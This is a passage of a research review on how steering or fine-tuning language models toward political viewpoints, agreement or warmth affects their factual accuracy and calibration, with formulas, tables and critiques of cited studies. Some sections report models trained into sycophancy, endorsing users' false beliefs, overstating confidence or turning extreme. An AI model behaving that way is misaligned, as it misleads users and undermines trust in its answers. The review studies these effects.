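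The size of the side effect also depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, Buchan told the model to talk like a friend in a casual chat. With that prompt, steering at half the main strength reduced agreement with correct facts by only 3 percent, but when Buchan asked for agreement neutrally, agreement fell from 100 to 70 percent.

Buchan then tested whether the network represents flattering and factual agreement differently. For each kind, Buchan found the subspace in which activations vary most. The two subspaces scored about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), while random splits of the same activations scored 0.32 on average. Yet the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces.

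Buchan concludes that researchers may not be able to control through steering everything they can detect in a model's activations. Suppose the first number in a toy network's activations is high when the model agrees out of flattery, and the second is high when it agrees with a fact. A probe can easily tell these apart, but a steering vector computed from a mixture of the two kinds of agreement might be (−1, −1), which lowers both numbers. In this network, the vector (−1, 0) would lower flattery alone, so the failure comes from the vector rather than the representation. Buchan limits the claim accordingly and thinks that steering individual attention heads might work better.

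The two subspaces may differ because the flattering and factual items covered different topics. Most of the flattering items were about things like pets and drinks, while the factual ones were about things like vaccines and the moon landing. Random splits don't control for this, since they put the same topics on both sides.

A more secure lesson is that the vector overlapped equally with both subspaces but affected one kind of agreement about six times as much as the other. Random vectors produced a gap of only 7 percentage points between the two, compared with 75 for the real one, so flattery isn't simply easier to disturb. (This control covered only some of the items, and the gap alone doesn't show how far random vectors lowered agreement with facts.)

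This evidence concerns agreement, not politics, and the steering results come from one small model. But a political vector could easily have the same flaw. If the conservative examples used to build it mostly reject proposals and the liberal ones mostly endorse them, adding the vector would make the model reject more statements of every kind, including true ones.

### Can the angle predict the side effects?

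Ong and colleagues measured side effects on a larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, and steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each behaviour that responded reliably. A separate model scored every output for all 67. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed the score for another in 33 to 50 percent of pairs. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

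Steering tended to make a model either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. This could mislead a study of political steering, because a model that writes more makes more factual claims and so has more chances to be wrong. A fair comparison would count errors per claim.

The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects depend on which of the two traits is steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. The effect of steering politics on truth and the effect of steering truth on politics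 therefore need separate experiments.

Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating what happens to a push as it travels through the network. Using ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix *W* that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer of the push. If *r* is a probe for the second behaviour at the later layer, the predicted side effect is

(*Wv*) · *r*

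For example, take *v* = (1, 0) and *r* = (0, 1), which are at right angles. If the layers in between add half of the first number to the second, *Wv* is (1, 0.5) and the predicted effect is 0.5. Among the 10 percent of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. None of the seven groups of behaviours was political, but the same calculation would work with a partisan vector as *v* and a truth probe as *r*, and it would take much less compute than a full steering experiment.

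### What a convincing test would need

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish between preserving a model's general abilities and preserving properties closely related to the one being steered. Many studies check general abilities, but few check the related properties. For political steering, these properties include the model's answers to factual questions that partisans dispute. A test therefore needs questions about facts close to the steered topic (how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate), facts about other political topics, and facts far from politics (where Hanoi is).

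It also needs both sides of each claim. The table gives invented figures for how often a model agrees with four statements before and after a conservative push, in three cases.

| | A $17 minimum wage would cost many jobs | A $17 minimum wage would cost few jobs | Hanoi is in Vietnam | Hanoi is in Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40% | 60% | 98% | 2% |
| New belief about wages | 70% | 30% | 98% | 2% |
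| Less willing to agree | 25% | 40% | 80% | 1% |
| General damage | 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The columns together make it reasonable to conclude that the model's beliefs about wages changed in the first case, but not in the other two. Agreement with the second statement falls in all three cases, so someone who tested only that statement might conclude that the beliefs changed every time.

To control for general damage, the researcher should compare the political vector with several random vectors of the same length, because a single one might happen to be unusually harmless. The political vector could still garble the model's writing more than random vectors do, so the researcher should also compare them at strengths where the text is equally fluent, and leave out strengths at which the model stops making sense.

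Refusals need to be counted separately from right and wrong answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that steering can change a model's score on a bias test by changing how often it answers. The same can happen with factual accuracy. If a steered model declines the hard questions, its accuracy will rise if refusals are excluded and fall if they count as errors, even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

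Even a clean result like the one in the table's second row could come from role-play. Besides asking the model to scrutinise its answer, the researcher could keep steering the model and ask it for a neutral forecaster's best estimate. If the estimate returned to its value before steering, the steering had probably changed only the character the model was playing.

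## Does steering a model towards accuracy change its politics?

Two groups have pushed language models towards accuracy, one by steering and the other by fine-tuning, and then measured the models' politics. Steering moved one model to the left and another to the right, while fine-tuning made nearly all the models favour left-leaning statements.

Both groups used TwinViews, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of political statements from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a woman's right to choose an abortion and the right-leaning one supports making abortion illegal. In another, one statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the other is that subsidies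 for it distort the market. The abortion pair is mostly about values and the energy pair is largely about cause and effect, so a change in a model's TwinViews score could reflect a change in either.

### Steering against hallucination

A model *hallucinates* when it makes something up or contradicts the text it is supposed to rely on. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of steering three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) against hallucination. Three of the methods use the direction given by the difference between the average activations for good and bad answers. One adds this direction to the activations, one removes it, and one resets the activations to a fixed baseline along it. The other two add a direction along which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

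In these experiments, steering changed the share of TwinViews pairs on which a model preferred the left-leaning statement by anywhere from -25 to +28 percentage points. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, especially when the researchers switched off a filter that rejects steering vectors with large effects on ordinary prompts.

Steering changed scores on reasoning tests by less than 2 points on average, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the political shifts. Comparing the two sets of figures exaggerates the contrast, though, because the reasoning figure is an average over many experiments and the political figures are extremes. A fairer comparison uses average changes on a test of everyday moral judgment, where steering against hallucination changed scores by 6.9 points, compared with 1.1 for reasoning.

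It is less clear that the steering made the models more accurate. The political swings came from steering models away from contradicting a supplied text. Some of those texts are deliberately false, and the correct answer is the one that matches the text, even if the model has learned otherwise. A model steered this way may simply defer more to documents. Steering against made-up facts is closer to steering towards accuracy, but it had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, two methods improved factual accuracy by about half.

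The political scores also have a weakness. Under the default settings, Llama failed to give a valid answer to 67 percent of the TwinViews questions, and Gemma to 35 percent. Siu and colleagues therefore scored the answer letter to which the model assigned the higher probability, regardless of what it wrote. If a model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.01, it counts as choosing A, and a tiny change in those numbers could reverse the recorded political choice. Qwen almost always gave a valid answer, and the paper doesn't describe large political swings for it. None of the five methods uses a random vector, so it is hard to know how far steering in an arbitrary direction would have moved the scores.

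### Why the opposite directions matter

Llama's move to the right counts against a fixed link between accuracy and left-leaning stances. If left-leaning statements were more accurate on the whole, and models had learned this, steering any of these models towards accuracy should move it left. Llama's vector might have captured deference to documents rather than accuracy, but so might Gemma's, and in that case Gemma's move to the left would not support the link.

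Both shifts still count as steering side effects, which needn't point the same way in every model. Averaging the two largest shifts would hide this, since +28 and −25 have a mean of only 1.5. Siu and colleagues avoid the problem by squaring the changes. If *y* is the score on one of *n* tests before steering and *y*′ is the score afterwards, their measure of side effects is

√[(1/*n*) Σ (*y*′ − *y*)²]

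Applied to the same two numbers, this gives 26.5.

They suggest that superposition, the packing of many features into too few dimensions, causes the side effects, but they call this a "candidate hypothesis" that their experiments don't test. It would explain why the shifts went in opposite directions, because accidental overlaps between features can differ from model to model. But it would also have fit two shifts to the left, or none, so the results give it little support.

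The side effects also depend on the steering method. Of the methods used to steer Llama against made-up facts, one also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while another made it do so more often. A political shift after steering may therefore be due more to the particular vector than to how the model represents accuracy.

Training can reverse how a social trait affects a model's judgements of truth. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models to check claims by social-media users with different jobs. In the base version of OLMo-2 32B, the direction for a lower-status job pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (cosine −0.24), and pushing activations towards lower status made the model more likely to answer "true". Fine-tuning on example chats removed this negative alignment, and the same kind of push then made "false" more likely.

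The effect on the model's answers was less than one percentage point, and it depended on the training recipe. Tülu 3, an open recipe, made Llama 3.1 70B's answers more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, but Meta's training of the same base model did not. The study is about jobs rather than politics, but it shows that a link of this kind can run in opposite directions in two models.

### From values back to accuracy

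Siu and colleagues also steered the models against social bias, which they measured with questions that invite stereotypes and with toxic statements about demographic groups. The steering closed less than 20 percent of the gap between the models' original scores and a perfect score, but it changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Across the three models, hallucination scores changed by an average of 2.2 points, with harm and benefit almost equal.

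Steering Llama towards better moral judgments with two of the methods made it contradict supplied texts less often, but also make up more facts and give more biased answers. So steering a model's values can change its factual accuracy, at least in small models. None of these tests measures whether the new errors favour a political side.

### Rewarding true statements

Fulay and colleagues had earlier found a more consistent pattern with fine-tuning. They studied *reward models*, which score possible replies so that developers can train a chatbot to produce replies with high scores. A reward model usually learns from pairs in which one reply is better than the other. If *r* is the score it gives, training reduces the loss

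*L* = −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better reply scores 2 points higher.

Fulay and colleagues first tested three existing reward models, which had learned from human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. That could reflect the opinions of the people who supplied the preferences, so the researchers trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each dataset, making 12 combinations.

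Left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12, and the gap usually grew with model size. This is a side effect of training, not of steering. A model that scores a statement highly also might not express that opinion in conversation.

### Why did they lean left?

Political material in the truthfulness datasets could have made the models lean left, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it and removed what they found before training. They found it in about 2 percent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. The science questions, for example, included 35 items on climate change. The models still leaned left after training on the remaining data.

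Style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. It leaned left after training on the AI-written facts, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. When it was trained on the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to the neural models' lean. Differences in short phrases are therefore unlikely to explain the results for those three, but a neural network could still respond to tone or sentence structure.

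A third explanation is that political statements have factual content, and that more of the left's claims are true. Hagendorff makes the strongest version of this argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). He argues that honest models follow expert consensus, which is closer to the left's position on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He cites Fulay and colleagues' result as support.

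The breakdown by topic doesn't fit this explanation very well. The table shows the models' general lean plus the adjustment for each topic. Positive numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Advantage of left-leaning statements |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 |
| Climate change | 0.07 |
| Minimum wage | 0.01 |
| Taxation | −0.03 |
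| Death penalty | −0.15 |

The lean was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, and almost twice as strong on LGBTQ+ rights, where the disagreement is mostly about values. On healthcare there was hardly any lean. If expert consensus were the main cause, the lean should have been strongest on climate change. Factual content may still explain part of the result, since a statement about clean energy and jobs can be more or less accurate.

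Later work on hallucination also complicates the idea that truth leans left. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles using only the article, then classified the political lean of the sentences it didn't support. Of these, 67.5 percent leaned left, and 63.2 percent did even when the article came from the right. If models leaned left only because the facts do, their unsupported claims shouldn't lean left too. But an unsupported claim can still be true. The classifier was also imperfect, scoring 0.74 out of 1 on whole articles, and it may have been less reliable on single sentences.

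### A lean that was already there

The models may have leaned left before anyone trained them for accuracy. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 175,000 documents from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Most weren't political, but there were 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

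A reward model trained on truthfulness data that is free of politics might still learn to reward statements that resemble what its original training text usually asserts, instead of statements that are true. The two coincide for simple facts, as they do for truth probes, but on political questions the reward model would favour whichever side had written more of the text.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in the training data correlated at about 0.9 with those of the OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 models. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the later versions, which counts against Hagendorff's view that the lean enters during later training. For Pythia, the family that matters here, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. Ceron and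 colleagues note that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model's stances.

Reward models do inherit other values from the models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on each, on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love". The original Llama and Gemma models differed in a similar way, and the difference generally grew with model size.

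Freedom and love don't correspond neatly to right and left, but the result shows why 11 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. All 12 combinations started from Pythia, so nearly all of them could have inherited the same lean from it.

The effect of size doesn't require training on truth either. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular language models with German political parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice questionnaire. The models were closest to left-leaning parties, and larger models were closer to them than smaller ones were.

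One way to test whether the left-wing lean came from Pythia or from the truthfulness data would be to train the same Pythia models to reward the *false* statement in each pair. They should still favour the left if the lean came from Pythia, but favour the right if it came from the data. A shift to the right alone wouldn't show whether truth or style was responsible. No known study has run this test.

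## Does changing a model's stance harm its calibration?

Pushing a model towards a new opinion could make it overconfident in its factual answers without changing their accuracy. No known study has changed a model's position on a contested question and then measured its calibration. In the closest tests, researchers trained a model to agree with its users or told it to answer as a particular kind of person. The training barely affected calibration. The assigned characters changed the models' stated confidence but had little effect on their accuracy.

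### Scoring confidence

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, for example with 60 to 70 percent in one bin and 70 to 80 percent in the next. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

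Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both. The table compares three models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% in every answer | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% in right answers, 0% in wrong ones | 70% | 0 | 0 |

For the model that is always 90 percent confident, each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The steering studies that scored only accuracy on MMLU could therefore have missed a large loss of calibration.

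ECE can miss political differences in calibration because overconfidence on one side can cancel out underconfidence on the other. Suppose a model steered to the political right gives 200 answers, all with 80 percent confidence. Of the 100 answers that suit conservatives, 65 are correct, and of the 100 that suit liberals, 95 are correct. Overall, 80 percent are correct, so the ECE is 0, even though the model is 15 points overconfident in the answers that suit conservatives and 15 points underconfident in those that suit liberals. A researcher would have to score the two groups separately to notice.

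### Probabilities and words

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as 0.9 for the letter B on a multiple-choice question. It can also mean the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. The two can differ widely. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that, on a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.68 for its token probabilities and 0.15 for its stated confidence.

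Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o 100 hard factual questions. When it answered each question and rated its confidence together, its average confidence was 87 percent and it got 31 percent right. When it was asked only to estimate how many of the questions it could answer, its estimate was 25 percent, and it got 36 percent right in a separate run. A study of steering would therefore need to ask for confidence in exactly the same way before and after steering the model.

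The best-known loss of calibration comes from *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI reported it for GPT-4 in 2023, and later work has found something similar in many other models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that base models of all sizes were generally well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, except that they were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. Post-training could break this calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased.

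Researchers have suggested several causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The chat format may be another cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this and finds that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

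Post-training can change a model's opinions, but it also changes the format, the tone and the reward for guessing. Any of these other changes could cause the loss of calibration, so the loss is not clear evidence of entanglement.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model solves a problem correctly, measured over 50 attempts. They trained another to predict the confidence the model reports, from 0 to 100, when asked to rate it without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

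As with stance and truth, the angle depended on the method. The cosine reached 0.26 when computed from differences of means instead of trained probes. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, so the activation direction for high confidence pointed partly away from the one for correct answers. Miao and Ungar suspect that the network represents effort on a hard problem as if it were engagement with it, but they haven't tested this.

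They then steered stated confidence. In Mistral 7B, adding a vector three quarters as long as a typical activation raised average confidence on the maths problems from 65 to 99 percent, and subtracting it lowered confidence to 23 percent. In this test the model only rated its confidence. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, larger changes in confidence came with larger losses of accuracy.

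Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a separate push for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match its chance of being right. This cut the ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. Some of the improvement comes from the labelled problems used to train and adjust the probe, but the activations must have contained information about the model's accuracy that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

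Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to remove overconfidence directly in two models with 3 billion parameters. They started with questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently. They put the correct answer in place of the wrong one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and recorded how the activations differed just before the model stated its confidence. This gave an overconfidence direction for each of the ten parts of the network that contributed most. They subtracted these directions at various strengths, with these results on a set of factual questions called PopQA:

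| Strength | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier score | Llama ECE | Llama Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Calibration improved up to a moderate strength and then got worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stronger push may disrupt useful information about confidence, or that an average direction may fit individual questions too poorly to be scaled up much. In Llama, the ECE fell between strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 but the Brier score rose, which shows why it helps to report both. A model that was right a fifth of the time and stated 20 percent confidence on every question would get an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. So some of the improvement may come from lower confidence on all questions rather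 than a better sense of which answers are right. On MMLU, the best settings reduced the ECE by only about 33 percent in Qwen and 57 percent in Llama.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering three models along a direction for correct answers improved both their accuracy and their calibration. Steering against hallucination can shift a model's politics, so it is worth checking whether steering for correct answers does too.

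Confidence also affects what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The changes they made with this vector were small, at most 6 percent of the length of a typical activation. Still, the model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7 percent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

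Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. But because it answered many more questions, wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions asked, while right answers rose from about 20 to about 50. A change of stance that made a model more confident could have the same effect, and a test that scored only the questions the model chose to answer would barely detect it.

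The vector may be more specific than its name suggests, because Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A vector built this way would be expected to affect abstention. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from moving probability between abstaining and the real answers, and about a quarter from changing how much confidence the model required before answering. In the unsteered models they tested, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but it still helped predict when a model would abstain.

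None of these experiments involved opinions, so any conclusion about stances is an inference. Partisan writing is often emphatic, so a political steering vector built from it might also point partly along the direction for stated confidence. The model might then say it is 90 percent sure where it used to say 70, even though a probe for its accuracy still predicted 70. This side effect of steering would harm users, but the model's factual world model could be unchanged.

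### Training for agreement and warmth

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training a model to please its users harms its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3 8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Confident wording raised the reward by up to 0.5. Sahoo also trained a control model on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. All the models then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and Sahoo measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

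The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The difference of 0.006 between the original model and the one trained to agree is well within chance (*p* = 0.38), and accuracy hardly changed either. The experiment found no collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo uses "collapse" to describe where the trend might lead with more training.

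The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the 95 percent confidence interval for each ECE was about 0.05 wide. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect. The reward encouraged confident wording, but the test measured token probabilities, so the model could have learned to sound much surer without any change in its ECE.

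Sahoo also used a separate set of questions to adjust each model's probabilities after training, and found that the agreeable model still had a higher ECE than the control (0.042 against 0.037). Sahoo treats this as lasting damage from the reward. But the original model's ECE after the same adjustment was 0.060, higher than both, so the comparison is weak evidence of damage.

Researchers have studied warmth more, but they have measured errors rather than calibration. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

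If a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent while its confidence stays at 80 percent, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20. If its confidence also falls to 60 percent, it remains perfectly calibrated. The error rate is the same in both cases, so error rates alone can't distinguish them.

It is also not certain that warmth caused the errors. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, fine-tuned three models on 15,870 chatbot conversations, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 74 to 65 percent with either version, so fine-tuning on that kind of conversation was enough to lower the score. Warmth may still have added to the losses on trivia, where Llama and Qwen lost about 4 more points with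 the warm replies than with the originals, though the third model, from DeepSeek, lost more with the originals. None of the paper's 11 benchmarks measures calibration, but a study of stance and calibration would need a similar control, a model fine-tuned on similar text that expresses no opinion.

### Assigned characters

Assigning a model a character has a clearer effect on its confidence. Xu and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models estimated how many of ten questions they could answer and, separately, answered them. They reported more confidence as experts and less as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

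Role-play is a natural explanation for this. A model playing a layman gives the low estimate a layman would give but then answers using everything it has learned, so its factual world model need not have changed.

Playing characters defined by race, gender or age also changed the models' stated confidence more than their accuracy. Llama and Claude were underconfident in all of these roles, and more so when playing women, while GPT-4o varied little. The paper describes the Asian character inconsistently, as more confident than the others in its introduction but as one of the underconfident ones in its conclusion. None of the characters was defined by politics.

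An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if a character makes it less confident. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), where models with assigned personalities judged search results, one personality improved overall calibration by reducing overconfidence. The other personalities' effects varied with the model and the data. A partisan character could therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on how confident the model was initially.

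Emergent misalignment is another change of character that might affect calibration. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured capability, coherence, refusal and eight kinds of bad behaviour, which included hallucination and sycophancy but not calibration. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways, so a loss of calibration in one wouldn't imply a loss in another. Training on false answers can strengthen an overconfidence trait, but the trait score doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Neither do the ratings of uncertainty disclosure that Ong and colleagues collected for steered models.

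### A test that could be run now

Researchers already have most of what they need to test how political steering affects calibration. Tam found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Miao and Ungar found confidence directions in the base version that also work in the Instruct version. A researcher could steer the model left and right, ask it factual questions on political and unrelated topics, and record its token probabilities, its stated confidence and the prediction of an accuracy probe. Random vectors would again be the control.

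If only the stated confidence rose, the steering would have changed how the model talks about its knowledge. If the probe also predicted higher accuracy on claims that suit the new stance, but the model was no more accurate on them, the steering would also have harmed the model's internal estimate of its own reliability by biasing it toward that stance.

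## Does fine-tuning on one viewpoint spread to other opinions and to factual claims?

Fine-tuning a model on one political viewpoint can change its opinions on subjects that the training data never mentions. It is much less clear whether this also changes what the model states as fact, because the main experiments scored the answers' political leaning and didn't check whether they were true.

### Two hundred economics answers

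In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning one favours progressive taxes on income and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, separately on each set of answers and then asked the resulting models about other subjects.

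An unmodified GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt *p* and a political dimension *k*, the ideological shift is

Δ*ₖ*(*p*) = *s̄ₖ*(*p*, fine-tuned model) − *s̄ₖ*(*p*, original model)

where *s̄* is the average score over repeated answers to the same prompt. If a model's answers about prison sentences averaged 0.55 before training and 0.25 afterwards, the shift would be −0.30, a move to the right. The table gives the average shifts for some of the ten topics.

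| Topic | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of all ten | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |

The right-trained model shifted further on criminal justice than on new economics questions, where its shift was −0.23. Answers to questions about holidays and food also shifted, but answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

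Fine-tuning data can shift a model's politics even if it doesn't look political. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who stresses diversity, moved it to the left by 0.15 on average.

Because GPT-4.1 was judging versions of itself, Graham and colleagues also ran two tests that need no judge. In the first, the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. The right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, the balanced model 60 percent and the left-trained model 84 percent. The second test compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Right-leaning training cut that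 gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training widened it to 0.072. These survey changes are small, but they go in the same direction as the judge's scores.

Some of the spread seems to come from word associations rather than beliefs. Graham and colleagues asked the models questions such as which way they would turn at a fork in the road or stir a pot. The original model chose "right" over "left" 44.5 percent of the time, the right-trained model 49 percent and the left-trained model 36 percent. Supporting free markets is not a reason to turn right at a fork. The models' choices between "east" and "west", words with no political meaning, didn't change.

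Other work suggests that opinions spread less evenly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), Jo trained a small Llama model to match how Americans as a whole answer survey questions. The training carried over better between closely related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. However, the model learned the distribution of opinions in a population, so the study did not test how a single viewpoint spreads.

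### The balanced control

Balanced training also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. On economics questions left out of the training, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model. A simpler explanation is that the original model leans slightly left and the balanced answers made it neutral.

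Either way, the balanced model is a better baseline than the original one, because it had the same questions, academic style and amount of training as the left- and right-leaning models. Compared with the balanced model, training on right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by about 0.15, and training on left-leaning answers moved it by about 0.25. The right-leaning effect is a quarter smaller than when measured from the original model.

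The control matters more for the paper's most alarming results. Graham and colleagues gave the models 85 prompts about far-right ideas, many written to draw out an extreme reply. On a scale from 0 (extreme) to 1 (safe), the original model scored 0.86, the balanced one 0.71 and the right-trained one 0.60. So balanced training produced more than half of the drop seen with right-leaning training. In an earlier run, the right-trained model also became more extreme on prompts about far-*left* ideas. A model trained to answer everything like an academic paper may simply be more likely to engage with a bad premise.

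That can't be the whole explanation. Eight of the prompts are simple questions that don't call for extreme answers, such as "What do you think about immigrants?" The right-trained model gave extreme answers to these 28 percent of the time, while the original and balanced models never did.

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B and found smaller shifts: −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training. Balanced training produced −0.06, so the judged scores give no evidence that the right-leaning content moved Gemma to the right. The forced choices do give such evidence, because Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39 percent of the time originally, 32 percent after balanced training and 21 percent after right-leaning training. The two tests also give different starting points for Gemma, since the judge placed the original model slightly left of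 centre even though it chose the left-leaning option less than half the time.

### Prompting with the same answers

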